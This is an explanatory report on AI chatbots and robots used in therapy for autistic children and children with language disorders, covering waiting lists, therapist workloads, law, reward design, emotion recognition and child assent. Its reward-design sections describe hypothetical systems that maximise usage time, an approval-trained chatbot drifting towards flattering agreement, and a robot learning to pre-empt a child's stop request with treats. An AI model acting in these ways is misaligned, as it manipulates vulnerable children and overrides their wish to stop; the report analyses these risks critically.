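In June 2026, 66,129 children in England were waiting for speech and language therapy, according to Cheung and Dyer (2026), in *Collaborative Healthcare in England, one year on*. Across all community health services, only 49% of children on waiting lists were within the 18-week target, compared with 85% of adults. The speech and language therapy list had grown by about 3% from 64,417 in August 2025. RCSLT's *SEND and speech, language and communication needs* (2026) notes that these figures cover only the wait for a first appointment, after which many children wait again for treatment.

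Waits for autism assessment are longer still. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) reports 294,792 open referrals in England in June 2026, about nine in ten of which had been open longer than the recommended 13 weeks. NHS England's *Autism Statistics, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives 270,701 for March, when services closed 13,153 referrals. At that rate, clearing the list would take about 21 months, even with no new referrals. These figures include adults and leave out community paediatric clinics, which assess many children. The total can also jump for administrative reasons. It rose by 9.9% in December 2025, mainly because one provider began to report its referrals.

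American figures are patchier. Fierce Healthcare describes a survey of 111 specialty centres in which nearly two-thirds had waits of more than four months for an autism evaluation. Cognoa, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI tool for diagnosing autism and had an interest in publicising long waits. The Nevada Aging and Disability Services Division calculated an average of 6.1 months between screening and diagnosis for 559 young children diagnosed in the year to June 2025. That probably understates the wait, because the state counted from each child's most recent screening and left out children who were still waiting. Paying for a private assessment can shorten the wait. Disability Scoop's *Parents Of Children With Autism Frustrated Over Long Wait Times* (2026) describes a mother who paid $3,000 to have her son assessed at 18 months, when he might otherwise have waited until he was almost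 five.

In poorer countries, many children have no clinic to go to. The World Health Organization estimates that many low- and middle-income countries have fewer than 10 skilled rehabilitation practitioners per million people. At that rate, a country of 30 million would have fewer than 300, including physiotherapists, occupational therapists and speech therapists. If a child would never have seen a clinician, a practice app doesn't replace one, but there is also no clinician to notice if the app assesses her speech incorrectly.

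### Too few therapists or too few posts

Part of the shortage comes from having too few clinicians to fill the available posts. In the UK, 14% of speech and language therapy posts were vacant among services that answered a 2025 survey, according to RCSLT's *Complete the 2026 workforce survey* (2026). In American schools, 79% of therapists told ASHA (2024) that there were more job openings than job seekers. ASHA (2025) found that 57% of therapists treating patients in paediatric hospitals worked at hospitals with unfilled funded posts.

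Some of the shortage of clinicians is due to a lack of money. RCSLT (2026) surveyed service leads in England. Of those who responded, 63% said they did not have enough qualified therapists, 24% said posts in their service had been frozen in the past year, and 15% said posts had been cut. The percentages are rough because the survey was voluntary and had only 132 responses.

The effect of an app depends partly on whether a service is short of therapists or money. If it has funding for a therapist but can't find one, an hour saved by the app can go to the next child on the waiting list. A service that can't afford the therapists it has may instead use the saved hour to justify cutting another post.

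### Forty children and one therapist

A conversational AI system could give children more practice between sessions, let clinicians provide the same care in fewer hours, or replace clinicians with cheaper care. Which of these happens depends partly on how much work the system creates.

In ASHA's *SLP Caseload and Workload Characteristics* (2024), American school therapists called a caseload of 40 children manageable, but the median was 50, and in Indiana it was 78. Full-time therapists spent an average of 22.6 hours a week on direct therapy. At that rate, a therapist who saw 40 children one at a time could give each about 34 minutes a week, although many therapists work with groups.

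Now suppose that each child also practises with a robot at home for 20 minutes on four days a week. The robots take up the therapist's time in three ways:

- **Setup.** She spends 90 minutes per child choosing goals, checking that the robot understands the child and showing the family how to use it. Over a 36-week school year, that averages 100 minutes a week.
- **Supervision.** She spends ten minutes a week per child looking at results and changing the exercises, or 400 minutes in all.
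- **Repair and questions.** The 12 families in the Yale home study made eight calls for help in a month. At that rate, 40 families would call about six times a week, which takes an hour at ten minutes a call.

The total is 560 minutes a week, or 14 minutes per child.

| | Each child's weekly time with the therapist | Each child's weekly practice with the robot | Therapist hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
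| No robot | 34 minutes | None | 22.6 |
| Robot added, and the school pays for more hours | 34 minutes | 80 minutes | 31.9 |
| Robot added, with no more hours | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 22.6 |
| Robot in place of sessions | None | 80 minutes | 9.3 |

Unless the school pays for another nine hours of a therapist's time each week, the extra practice takes away about 40% of each child's time with her. The exchange could still be worthwhile, but only if what the child practises with the robot carries over to people. The therapist would save time only if she shortened each child's sessions by more than 14 minutes.

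If the school dropped the sessions altogether, one therapist could in principle oversee about 97 children in the same 22.6 hours. The actual number would be lower, because the additional children would also need assessments and paperwork.

The result depends most on how closely the therapist supervises the robots. If she checked each child's progress every four weeks instead of weekly, the robots would take up only 6.5 minutes of her time per child. But if she listened to everything the robots said, she would have 53 hours of recordings to review each week. The Royal College's rule that therapists check every AI output before using it is practical for a worksheet, but hardly for a robot that makes up its own sentences.

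Another way to save time might be to use AI for paperwork, so that no child would have to talk to a machine. ASHA's therapists spent six hours a week on documentation. Halving that would free three hours a week, or four and a half minutes per child.

### Who was in the room

Most of the systems tested so far needed at least as much adult time as ordinary therapy or play.

| System | Ages | Who was with the child |
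|---|---|---|
| Pivotal response treatment with NAO (Netherlands) | 3–8 | A therapist, who operated the robot, and a parent |
| European clinic trial | 4.4 on average | A therapist, who supervised the robot |
| NAO with minimally verbal children (Italy) | 4–12 | A therapist |
| AACessTalk (South Korea) | 5–15 | A parent |
| Yale home robot | 6–12 | A caregiver |
| Noora | 11–35 | Nobody, by design |

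In the three clinic trials, the robot did not free the therapist to see another child. The home systems used parents' time instead, which costs a health service nothing, but a single mother who works evenings would struggle to find that time. Noora comes closest to working without a therapist or parent, but its youngest users were 11.

*The Effects of Robots on Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Wang, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on whether adult involvement matters. This meta-analysis of 58 effect sizes from 14 studies of 408 autistic children found a large average benefit (d = 0.829, 95% CI 0.657 to 1.000). The benefit was smaller when teachers were less involved and larger when sessions were longer.

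That pattern fits the view that a robot works as a teacher's tool, but doesn't prove it. Nobody randomly assigned the level of teacher involvement across the 14 studies, so those with an active teacher may also have had better lessons or children who were easier to teach. Teachers who help run the sessions may also rate the results more generously. And if children learn more when a teacher joins in, some of that learning may come from the teacher and would have happened without the robot.

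The average also looks too precise. If all 408 children had taken part in trials with two equal groups, and the robot had worked equally well in every trial, the confidence interval would extend about 0.20 on either side of the average. The published interval extends only 0.17, even though results differed significantly between kinds of study. Studies that compare children with themselves can be more precise, but they also count ordinary development as a benefit. Treating several results from the same children as independent would also narrow the interval.

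A better test would give every child the same robot and exercises and randomly vary the adult's role. A teacher might lead the session, sit nearby and help only when asked, or stay in another room. If children learned as much with the teacher in another room, one adult could look after several children at once. Until someone runs such a trial, Kim and Jeon seem right to conclude that robots should support care by people, with a trained person to help, and that the evidence does not yet justify routine use.

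### What the machines cost

Nobody appears to have published a full cost study of robot or chatbot treatment for autistic children or children with language disorders. David and colleagues refer to the advantages of "portable and cost-effective setups", but their abstract gives no prices or staff hours. Even if the equipment is cheaper, a robot only adds to the cost of treatment when a therapist attends every session and the children do equally well without it.

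The equipment alone could be expensive for a school. Forty new Moxie robots with a year's service would cost about $34,000 at current prices, and there is no good evidence that Moxie, a companion product, teaches anything. An app on a tablet the family already owns would be far cheaper. But a fair comparison would also count therapists' hours for training and supervision, parents' time, and the cost of starting again if the company closes.

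A study would also have to compare conversational AI with other inexpensive ways to practise, such as working with a trained assistant or a parent who has a list of words. A parent can also practise the words with the child during everyday activities, such as a trip to the supermarket.

### Who gains from replacing people

A school that must provide therapy to 50 children and can't fill a therapist post has a strong reason to count time with an app as therapy. A health service may have a similar reason. The official wait in England ends at the first appointment, so a service could improve its figures by seeing a child once, giving her an app and leaving her to wait for treatment, since that later wait isn't counted.

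Reform could strengthen this temptation. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) found that diagnosis had become the main gateway to support, and called for help to begin according to need, before any diagnosis. That would be good for a three-year-old who now gets nothing until he is assessed. But a service without spare therapists will look for help it can give everyone on the waiting list at once, and an app is the obvious candidate.

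An insurer saves money if an app replaces 20 hours of therapy, but a clinic paid by the hour loses income. In the United States, the usual billing code for ABA pays for each 15 minutes that a technician spends face to face with one child. A clinic can therefore charge for a session in which a technician uses a robot, but not for a child practising alone at home. This encourages clinics to keep technicians in sessions, even when practice at home might do the child more good. If insurers instead paid a fixed sum per child, the clinic would save money on every hour of therapy that a machine replaced.

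Managers sometimes push for cheaper care than clinicians think is right. In ASHA's 2025 survey, 30% of speech therapists in skilled nursing facilities reported pressure to treat patients in groups when individual therapy was appropriate. Most of those patients are elderly adults, and the pressure didn't involve AI, but a practice app would offer managers a similar saving.

There is no well-documented case of an autistic child or a child with a language disorder losing human treatment because a machine was available. A4A Ontario claims this is already happening but names no centre. The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring, because hardly anyone is looking for them. The surveys of vacancies and caseloads count therapists, posts and children, and would not show whether software had replaced a child's weekly session.

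School records could show whether AI practice software extends or replaces speech therapists' work. American schools record how many minutes of speech therapy each child should receive, and often how many the child gets. Researchers could compare these minutes before and after districts buy the software, and against districts that have not yet bought it. If minutes with a therapist fell only in the districts that bought it, that would be good evidence of substitution. If those minutes stayed the same and children practised more, the software would be extending care, as its makers promise.

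### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest American laws on AI in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, but they need the client's written consent if a session is recorded. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

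The law covers mental and behavioural health, so it probably doesn't apply to an app that teaches the r sound. ABA is harder to classify, because it treats behaviour but often aims to teach communication. Much may depend on how the state interprets "behavioral health".

The ban on therapeutic conversation could also prohibit supervised use while allowing unsupervised use. If a psychologist sits beside an autistic seven-year-old while a robot with a language model talks to him about being angry, the psychologist may be breaking the law, even though many clinicians prefer this kind of supervised use. The law exempts self-help and educational materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so the boy's parents might legally buy much the same program and leave him alone with it.

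Other states have set different limits. Nevada, which acted shortly before Illinois, bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental or behavioural health care. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. A California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. The California law protects parents from misleading advertisements, but a school could still give children a chatbot that is clearly labelled as one.

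### Medical device rules

In both the United States and Britain, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates apps sold to treat autism or diagnose a language disorder, but it may not regulate an app sold for "practising conversation", even if the exercises are identical. A company can therefore avoid much of the scrutiny by claiming less, and parents may not notice the difference between "treats" and "supports".

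The FDA treats powered augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) systems as medical devices when they are meant for people whose impairments prevent ordinary communication, but it exempts most of them from review before sale. The exemption suits a tablet that speaks the symbols a child taps. It may not be enough when a language model writes the sentence, because the model could invent a complaint of pain that misleads a doctor.

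Even a full regulatory review wouldn't determine whether a school that buys an app may then reduce its therapist's hours. The regulator can decide that the app is safe and effective for its stated use, and can require a prescription.

### A child's right to services at school

Education law probably offers the strongest protection against replacement for a child already receiving help. Under the US Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a school must write a plan for each eligible child that states which services the child will get, how often and for how long. The people who provide those services must meet the state's professional standards. If a child's plan specifies 30 minutes with a speech-language therapist twice a week, the school can't substitute an hour with an app. The school must still provide the sessions when a therapist's position is vacant, and parents can ask for extra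 sessions later to make up for any the child missed.

However, the school can propose a new plan, such as 20 minutes a day with an app and one visit a month from the therapist. Parents who object can ask for a hearing, and the existing services generally continue until the dispute ends. In Endrew F., a 2017 case about an autistic boy, the Supreme Court held that a plan must be reasonably calculated to let a child make progress appropriate in light of his circumstances. A parent could use the weak evidence on carry-over to argue that the new plan fails this test. But hearings take time and money, and a family that has already waited a year may accept the school's plan.

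In England, a council must secure the special educational provision set out in a child's Education, Health and Care Plan, which usually includes any speech and language therapy. Most children with speech, language and communication needs have no such plan. RCSLT's *SEND provision and reform* (2026) reports that almost 400,000 children in England have these needs as their main special educational need, and RCSLT says that services often limit support to those with plans. Children without plans have no comparable right to a set number of sessions, so a service could more easily offer them an app instead of therapy.

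A plan that promises "access to a communication programme" leaves room for a robot to replace the therapist, while one that specifies "thirty minutes a week of individual therapy from a speech and language therapist" does not. Parents who want a person to treat their child should ask the school to change the vaguer wording before they agree to the plan.

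## Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

A school plan can guarantee a child thirty minutes a week with a therapist without specifying what the therapist should work on. Conversational AI makes that choice harder to see because people make it in three places. Developers choose what the system maximises, researchers and companies choose what to measure, and usually a parent or clinician chooses the child's own targets. These choices can easily conflict. A company might tune a robot to keep a six-year-old playing, and researchers might count how often he looks at it, while his parents hope he will make a friend.

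### What an adaptive robot maximises

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes Kiwi, a robot that played maths games with 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 in their homes for about six weeks. Kiwi is old and did not use a language model, but its developers published exactly what it was built to maximise.

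Kiwi used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn the most. There were ten types of game with five levels of difficulty, so Kiwi had 50 combinations to learn about. For a game at level c, the reward was

R = c if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and R = −c if the child made more.

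Suppose Kiwi estimates the average reward for level 4 of a counting game at 2.0, and a girl finishes the level with two mistakes. The reward is 4, so Kiwi raises its estimate a little, perhaps to 2.2. If she stays within five mistakes 60% of the time at level 4, the average reward there is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. If she does so 95% of the time at level 2, the average there is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8, and Kiwi will settle on level 2 over level 4. It will switch to level 4 once she succeeds there more than about 73% of the time.

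This formula contains a theory of teaching, that a child should work at the hardest level she can manage. It gives no credit for enjoyment. A second formula, for hints, contains another theory:

R = 5 − f / (m + h + 1), without the 5 if the child made more than five mistakes.

Here f is how much help the hint gives (from 1 to 4), m is the number of mistakes, and h is the number of times the child asked for help. If Kiwi gives its fullest hint after one mistake, it earns 5 − 4/2 = 3. If it gives its vaguest hint after four mistakes, it earns 5 − 1/5 = 4.8. Kiwi therefore earns more by letting a child struggle for a while. That might suit a child who likes to work things out, but not one who gives up after a second mistake.

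Kiwi needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before its choice of difficulty began to settle. The seven children whose recordings were good enough to analyse were engaged 65% of the time on average, and this neither rose nor fell over the study. Children who ended up at low difficulty levels were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suggest that this was because they first had to play many games that were too hard. If so, the children who found maths hardest were also the most affected by the time the robot took to learn.

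The 16 children who took both maths tests improved by about half a standard deviation. There was no control group, and all the children were also in full-time education and therapy. The test scores children against others their age, which adjusts for some ordinary development but not for practice from having taken the test before. The improvement also can't be credited to the adaptive formulas alone, because the first two children used the robot before the formulas were finished.

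### Two rewards for the same child

Suppose a talking robot has just told a seven-year-old autistic boy a story about trains. The table gives invented averages for three things the robot could do next.

| Next action | Further minutes with the robot | Approaches to another person in the next half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tell another train story | 14 | 0.1 |
| Start a quiz about faces | 6 | 0.2 |
| Suggest he show his sister his drawing of a train | 2 | 0.9 |

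A robot that earns its reward from minutes of use will tell another story. One that earns it from approaches to people will send him to his sister. A developer could combine the two:

R = minutes + w × approaches.

The story then scores 14 + 0.1w and the sister scores 2 + 0.9w, which are equal when w is 15. The developer has to decide whether approaching another person once is worth more than 15 minutes of use, and can't determine that from data on the boy.

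Rewarding approaches also has problems. The robot might send him to his sister ten times in an evening, including when she is doing homework or he is tired of people after school. It might also count snatching her pencil as an approach. Neither reward measures how he feels. In the Qrobot trial by Meng and colleagues, the children who kept their robot became calmer but lost interest in people.

Minutes are also easier for a company to measure, because the robot can count them itself. Counting approaches in the next room would require a camera there or a parent willing to keep a record. A company may therefore end up maximising minutes without deciding that they matter most. One safeguard is to keep some decisions out of the reward. *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* describes the aim of letting a robot adapt to each person while the therapist stays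 in control of the session. At home, the boy's parents could set a daily limit that no reward can override.

### How approval makes a chatbot agreeable

Developers commonly tune chatbots by asking people to compare pairs of replies. They train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly.

Suppose a 12-year-old autistic girl writes that her friend Mia hasn't answered a message and must hate her. One reply says that this is awful and she deserves better friends. Another says that it sounds upsetting, but Mia may be busy, and suggests asking her tomorrow. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, a standard scoring model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 higher than the second.

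Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for departing too far from its earlier habits. If the weight of that penalty is 0.1 and the chatbot was at first equally likely to give either reply, training pushes the odds towards

e^(0.405/0.1) ≈ 57 to 1

in favour of the first. Six raters in ten preferred the agreeable reply, but the chatbot would give it about 98% of the time. Real training is messier than this, but it can exaggerate a mild preference in the same way.

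The raters judge the reply when they read it, and nobody checks whether the girl spoke to Mia the next day. Asking her to rate the reply would not solve this, because she might also prefer to hear that she was right. Asking clinicians to choose the better reply, as ASD-iLLM's Chinese developers did in effect, can make a chatbot less agreeable. But the clinicians' choices also reflect their own theory of teaching, which in that case was applied behaviour analysis (ABA).

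### What a language model assumes about autism

A language model also picks up assumptions from its training text. In simulations by Park and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini portrayed autistic characters as dependent on others. The four characters were college students aged 20 and 21 who had an afternoon to finish a group assignment. Each was the autistic character in 30 of the 120 simulations, and the other three knew that this character was autistic. After each conversation, the model answered questions as each of the two characters who had taken part.

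When a question did not mention autism, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with an autistic partner 58% of the time and with a non-autistic partner 43% of the time. The researchers also asked about autism directly:

| What the character reported | Non-autistic characters | Autistic characters |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the other differently because that person was, or was not, autistic | 77% | 39% |
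| Had difficulties with the other for the same reason | 35% | 76% |

The autistic characters nevertheless rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10 and mostly denied that anyone had treated them differently. In their explanations, non-autistic characters were patient and offered help, and autistic characters were grateful. In the model's output, noise and mess were problems only for the autistic characters.

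The direct questions probably shaped some of these answers. Asking a language model whether a character had difficulties because a partner was not autistic may prompt it to invent some. The researchers could have tested this by describing one student as left-handed, or new to the college, and asking the same questions. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat the conversations as independent when many came from the same simulations. The 58% and 43% are the most convincing figures, because that question was worded the same way for both kinds of partner.

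GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may differ. But a chatbot coach with similar assumptions could set an autistic boy the goal of accepting help even though he wanted to lead the project. Park and colleagues propose designing models around the double empathy problem. The evidence for that theory is mixed, so it may be safer for a chatbot to ask the boy what went wrong than to assume either side was at fault.

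Researchers also make assumptions about what counts as a good outcome. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on stories about social blunders, using data from November 2023. They reasoned that a model would have to do as well as non-autistic people before it could help autistic people. GPT-4 did about that well, but up to 42% of its answers contained words such as "maybe", which the researchers treated as a drawback for autistic users. If a classmate walks off without a word, however, "maybe she was upset" is better advice than a confident guess, even though some people find hedged answers hard to use.

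### Eye contact as a target

The choice of measure matters especially for eye contact. *Using a Socially Assistive Robot to Improve Attention in Children with Autism* (2026) reports a study of four autistic children of similar age with severe symptoms, who did the same tablet-based lessons first with a human instructor and then with a robot. They looked at the robot more often and for longer than at the instructor, and all four preferred the robot's sessions. This is useful if the aim is to keep a child at a lesson. However, the children were looking at a robot, and the abstract does not report what they learned or whether they communicated more.

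Researchers have reason to count eye contact because a camera or an observer can record it in a child who doesn't speak, and it changes within weeks, whereas friendships take much longer. *Assessing pragmatic abilities of small children with and without ASD diagnosis* explains that where young children look can show joint attention and what they intend to communicate. A two-year-old who looks from a biscuit to his mother and back is probably asking for it. That shift in gaze is the useful information, and a drill that rewards him for staring at her eyes would miss it.

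Many autistic people object to eye contact as a goal. *Listening with Humility* (Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 226 autistic adults about the goals of ABA. The overwhelming majority said that clinicians should never teach children to make more eye contact, or should treat it as a very low priority. They strongly approved of teaching children to communicate and to say "stop" or "no".

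Trevisan, Roberts and colleagues (2017) give some of the reasons in *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder experience eye contact?*. They analysed what 364 teenagers and adults had said online about eye contact. Among comments on what it feels like, the largest group, about 17%, described difficulty combining what they saw with what they heard. Only about 5% described physical pain. People who write about eye contact online are probably more troubled by it than most, and the researchers could not confirm their diagnoses.

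If looking at a face makes it harder to listen, a boy who has learned to make eye contact may understand less of what he hears. *Altered interactive dynamics of gaze behavior during face-to-face interaction in autistic individuals*, an eye-tracking study, fits this explanation. It reports that autistic people broke eye contact more often than non-autistic people of similar age and IQ, especially while listening, and that they found the conversation more unpleasant. The study did not test whether looking away helped them understand.

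Eye contact does not distress every autistic child. Trevisan and colleagues cite an experiment in which autistic two-year-olds whose attention had been drawn to an adult's eyes looked away no sooner than other children. *The Effectiveness of an Augmented Reality-Based Early Intervention Program Using Interactive Games* reports that young autistic children made much more eye contact after 24 half-hour sessions, and suggests that reduced eye contact may be partly a lack of skill rather than a fixed aversion. But children can learn to do unpleasant things for a reward, so the increase doesn't show that they were comfortable.

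Some autistic people want to make more eye contact, for example because they expect a job interviewer to judge them by it. Trevisan and colleagues found people asking one another for advice on how to do this. Garvey, Ryan and Murphy (2024) interviewed nine people for *Deliberate and Self-Conscious Adaptation of Eye-Contact by Autistic Adults* and found that some learn their eye contact is unusual only when someone tells them. A 15-year-old who asks to practise for an interview is in a different position from a four-year-old who gets a sweet each time he looks up.

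For most children, a trial could measure what eye contact is supposed to achieve. An observer could count how often a child notices what someone else is attending to, gets a message across or shows that he has heard. A boy who keeps his eyes on his train and says "Grandma's here" when his father turns towards the door has done all three.

### Inferring feelings from faces

Some developers want robots to recognise a child's emotions and respond to them. If a robot misreads an emotion, it may change the lesson or repeat something it wrongly classified as making the child happy.

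Software that reads emotions from faces is trained mostly on adults and is unreliable with children in general. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five widely used models. The models were right 66% to 96% of the time on posed studio photographs, 49% to 64% on more varied photographs of children aged 2 to 8, and 30% to 42% on one set of videos of children reacting spontaneously. Always answering "happy" would have scored 34% on those videos.

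All five models tended to mistake fear for surprise, and they were less accurate when children's mouths were open, as happens when they talk. They were also slightly less accurate when children aged 10 to 17 looked away from the camera. That could put autistic children who avoid eye contact at a disadvantage, though the study did not test this. Adjusting the last stage of each model with examples from a few dozen children made the models much more accurate, but the improvement did not carry over to other collections of photographs.

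Kiejdo, Depka Prądzinska and Zawadzka (2025), in *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, studied autistic children aged up to 12 who sang, imitated gestures and played other games with the robot Kaspar. A commercial program called FaceReader identified the children's emotions correctly 40% of the time. Most of the examples were of a few common emotions, so the researchers also averaged its accuracy over the six emotions, which gave 18%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

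Combining FaceReader with a wristband that measured sweating, heart rate and skin temperature raised these figures to 68% and 64%. But three students had chosen the correct emotions by watching the videos, so the system was trained to match their judgments rather than the children's. It always chose one of the six emotions, even for moments when the students had seen none. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports 90% agreement with experts when a NAO robot called autistic children by name, but experts can also misread a face.

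Bartl-Pokorny, Pykała and colleagues (2021), in *Robot-Based Intervention for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, reviewed 50 studies, nearly all with children and teenagers, and found that recognising basic emotions was among the skills researchers most often trained. Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, recorded autistic and non-autistic adults expressing anger, happiness and sadness, and found that the two groups' faces moved differently. If autistic children's faces differ in similar ways, a robot that teaches one standard happy face and corrects the others may be teaching children to look less autistic.

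### The European limits on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Teaching without emotions*, prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software may detect that someone is smiling, but concluding that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors students' attention as an example of a banned use. A classroom robot that tracks whether an autistic pupil is bored could therefore be illegal, even if his teacher finds it helpful.

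The medical exception could matter a great deal for these children. The Act's preamble, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, mentions "systems intended for therapeutical use", so a speech therapist who treats a boy at his school might be able to use a system that his class teacher cannot. But a company could call an ordinary classroom product therapeutic, so regulators will have to look at what the product does. The ban does not cover a toy that a family uses at home, where its guesses might go unchecked.

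Illinois's law on AI in therapy forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect clients' emotions, which is close to what the European exception permits. Neither law makes the software more accurate, so a therapist who may legally use it should still treat a reading of "sad" as a reason to ask the child or look more closely.

### Choosing goals with the child

Jordan, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *Priorities and Perspectives Regarding Goals and Outcomes of Support for Autistic Children*, reviewed 15 studies of what people want for autistic children up to age 12. Communication and mental health were high priorities in about half the studies, and autonomy was in six. Reducing autistic traits was a low priority in four. Autistic adults and professionals mostly agreed in recent studies, while parents' views varied more. Some caregivers put spoken language first, partly for safety.

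The participants were autistic adults, parents and professionals, so the review doesn't show what autistic children want for themselves. The review may also miss many families' priorities, because most participants whose ethnicity was recorded were white and most of the studies recruited online.

A clinician can learn something about what a child wants even if the child speaks little. She can offer him pictures of activities, watch which ones he returns to, and ask his family what upsets him most often. He might point to a picture of the playground and push away one of the dining hall. A girl with developmental language disorder (DLD) might say she wants to finish a joke before someone else does. Her therapist could still work on verb endings, but would judge the work partly by whether the girl's classmates got the joke.

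Autistic people could also help choose what a system rewards and what a trial measures, which most robot researchers have not asked them to do. They would need to see the plan before developers write the software, and have the authority to remove a target. Adults with DLD could do the same for language apps. Neither group can speak for every child, but they may notice that a reward for sitting still would penalize a child who listens better while rocking.

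### The right to stop

A parent gives legal consent to treatment, but a child can also give or withhold assent, meaning their own agreement. Mathur and colleagues note that American behaviour analysts are now expected under their ethics code to attend to assent, and that a clinician can respect it even if the child can't express it in speech. A minimally verbal boy might show assent by coming to the table when the robot appears, and withdraw it by pushing the robot away, covering his ears or leaving.

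A system could respect this in four steps:

1. Before the first session, the clinician and parents write down how this child shows yes, no and "I need a break".
2. The child gets a stop button or card, and practises using it when nothing is wrong.
3. When he uses it, the robot stops at once, without a sad face or a plea for one more game.
4. An adult then finds out whether he wants a rest, an easier task or no more robot that day.

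The robot's reward must also not fall when a child stops a session. If the reward counts minutes, each press of the stop button lowers it, and the robot may learn to put off tasks that lead the child to stop, or to offer a treat just before he usually reaches for the stop card. Developers could exclude sessions that the child stops from the reward calculation and report the number to the clinician.

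A boy who stops every session after two minutes may gain nothing from the sessions, which is a real drawback. But his therapist can learn from his refusals. If he stops only when the robot asks about faces, the problem may be the exercise. If he leaves whenever the robot is switched on, the therapist should try something else.

### Scoring goals that differ between children

Trials usually give every child the same test, which is a poor fit when the children have different goals. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced goal attainment scaling in 1968 to deal with this problem in mental health services. Before treatment, the people involved describe five possible results for each goal, scoring the expected result 0, the two better results +1 and +2, and the two worse ones −1 and −2.

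An eight-year-old autistic boy and his parents might agree on two goals:

| Score | Asks for a break, by any means, out of ten times he needs one | Joins a lunchtime game he wants to play, days a week |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0–1 | 0 |
| −1 (where he starts) | 2–3 | 1 |
| 0 (expected) | 4–5 | 2 |
| +1 | 6–7 | 3 |
| +2 | 8–10 | 4–5 |

Each goal i has a score xᵢ and a weight wᵢ for its importance. The usual formula for the combined score is

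T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √(0.7 Σwᵢ² + 0.3 (Σwᵢ)²).

The 0.3 is an assumption about how closely the goals are related. A child who reaches exactly the expected level on every goal scores 50.

Suppose asking for a break matters twice as much to the boy as joining a game, so the weights are 2 and 1. He starts at −1 on both goals, which gives a T of about 38. Three months later, he asks for a break six times in ten (+1) but still joins a game only once a week (−1). Then

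T = 50 + 10 × (2 × 1 + 1 × −1) / √(0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9) ≈ 54.

If his parents had set the weights and cared twice as much about the game, the same behaviour would give a T of about 46. With equal weights, it would be 50. The boy's result could therefore count as better than expected, worse than expected or as expected, depending on whose priorities were used. Researchers should report each goal separately as well as the total, and say who chose the weights.

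The method is also easy to abuse. A company that helps write the goals could set the expected level so low that nearly every child reaches it. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the levels before they assign children to groups, asking an outside clinician whether the levels are equally demanding, and having someone score the children without knowing their groups. Even then, if this boy and a girl learning to tell jokes both have a T of 54, they haven't necessarily made the same progress.

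### When parent and child disagree

Parents and children sometimes want different things. A mother may want her seven-year-old son to speak, because a stranger may not understand his tablet in an emergency, but he may prefer to communicate with the tablet. Both can get much of what they want if he keeps the tablet at all times and his therapist offers short speech games that he can refuse. Taking the tablet away to make him talk would leave him unable to object.

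Parents can reasonably insist that a child learn some way to call for help, much as they insist that he wear a seat belt, but they have less reason to insist on a particular method, such as learning it from a robot he dislikes. When a goal mainly concerns how he appears to others, such as making eye contact or keeping his hands still, parents should usually accept his refusal, because he bears the discomfort and the benefit to him is uncertain.

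A child's say should grow with age and understanding, and shouldn't depend on how well she talks. A 14-year-old with DLD may agree to a plan because she can't follow the explanation quickly enough to question it. Her therapist could explain the plan in short sentences, ask her to say or draw what will happen, and discuss it again a few days later without her parents in the room. If she then says she doesn't want a chatbot to correct her messages, her parents would need a strong reason to overrule her.

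A nine-year-old boy might happily talk to a robot until bedtime, while his father wants him to play outside. The boy's enthusiasm is a poor guide to how long he should use it, especially if the company designed it to hold his attention. His father can limit the time, as he would with television, and let the boy choose what he and the robot talk about.

If they can't agree, a short trial may help. The family could write down what would make them stop, then spend four weeks on the goal that is easier to undo. Each week, the boy and his parents could each tell a therapist with no stake in selling the product how it was going. The boy could use pictures if he preferred. If his scores rose but he increasingly tried to avoid the sessions, the therapist should treat the avoidance as a reason to change the plan.
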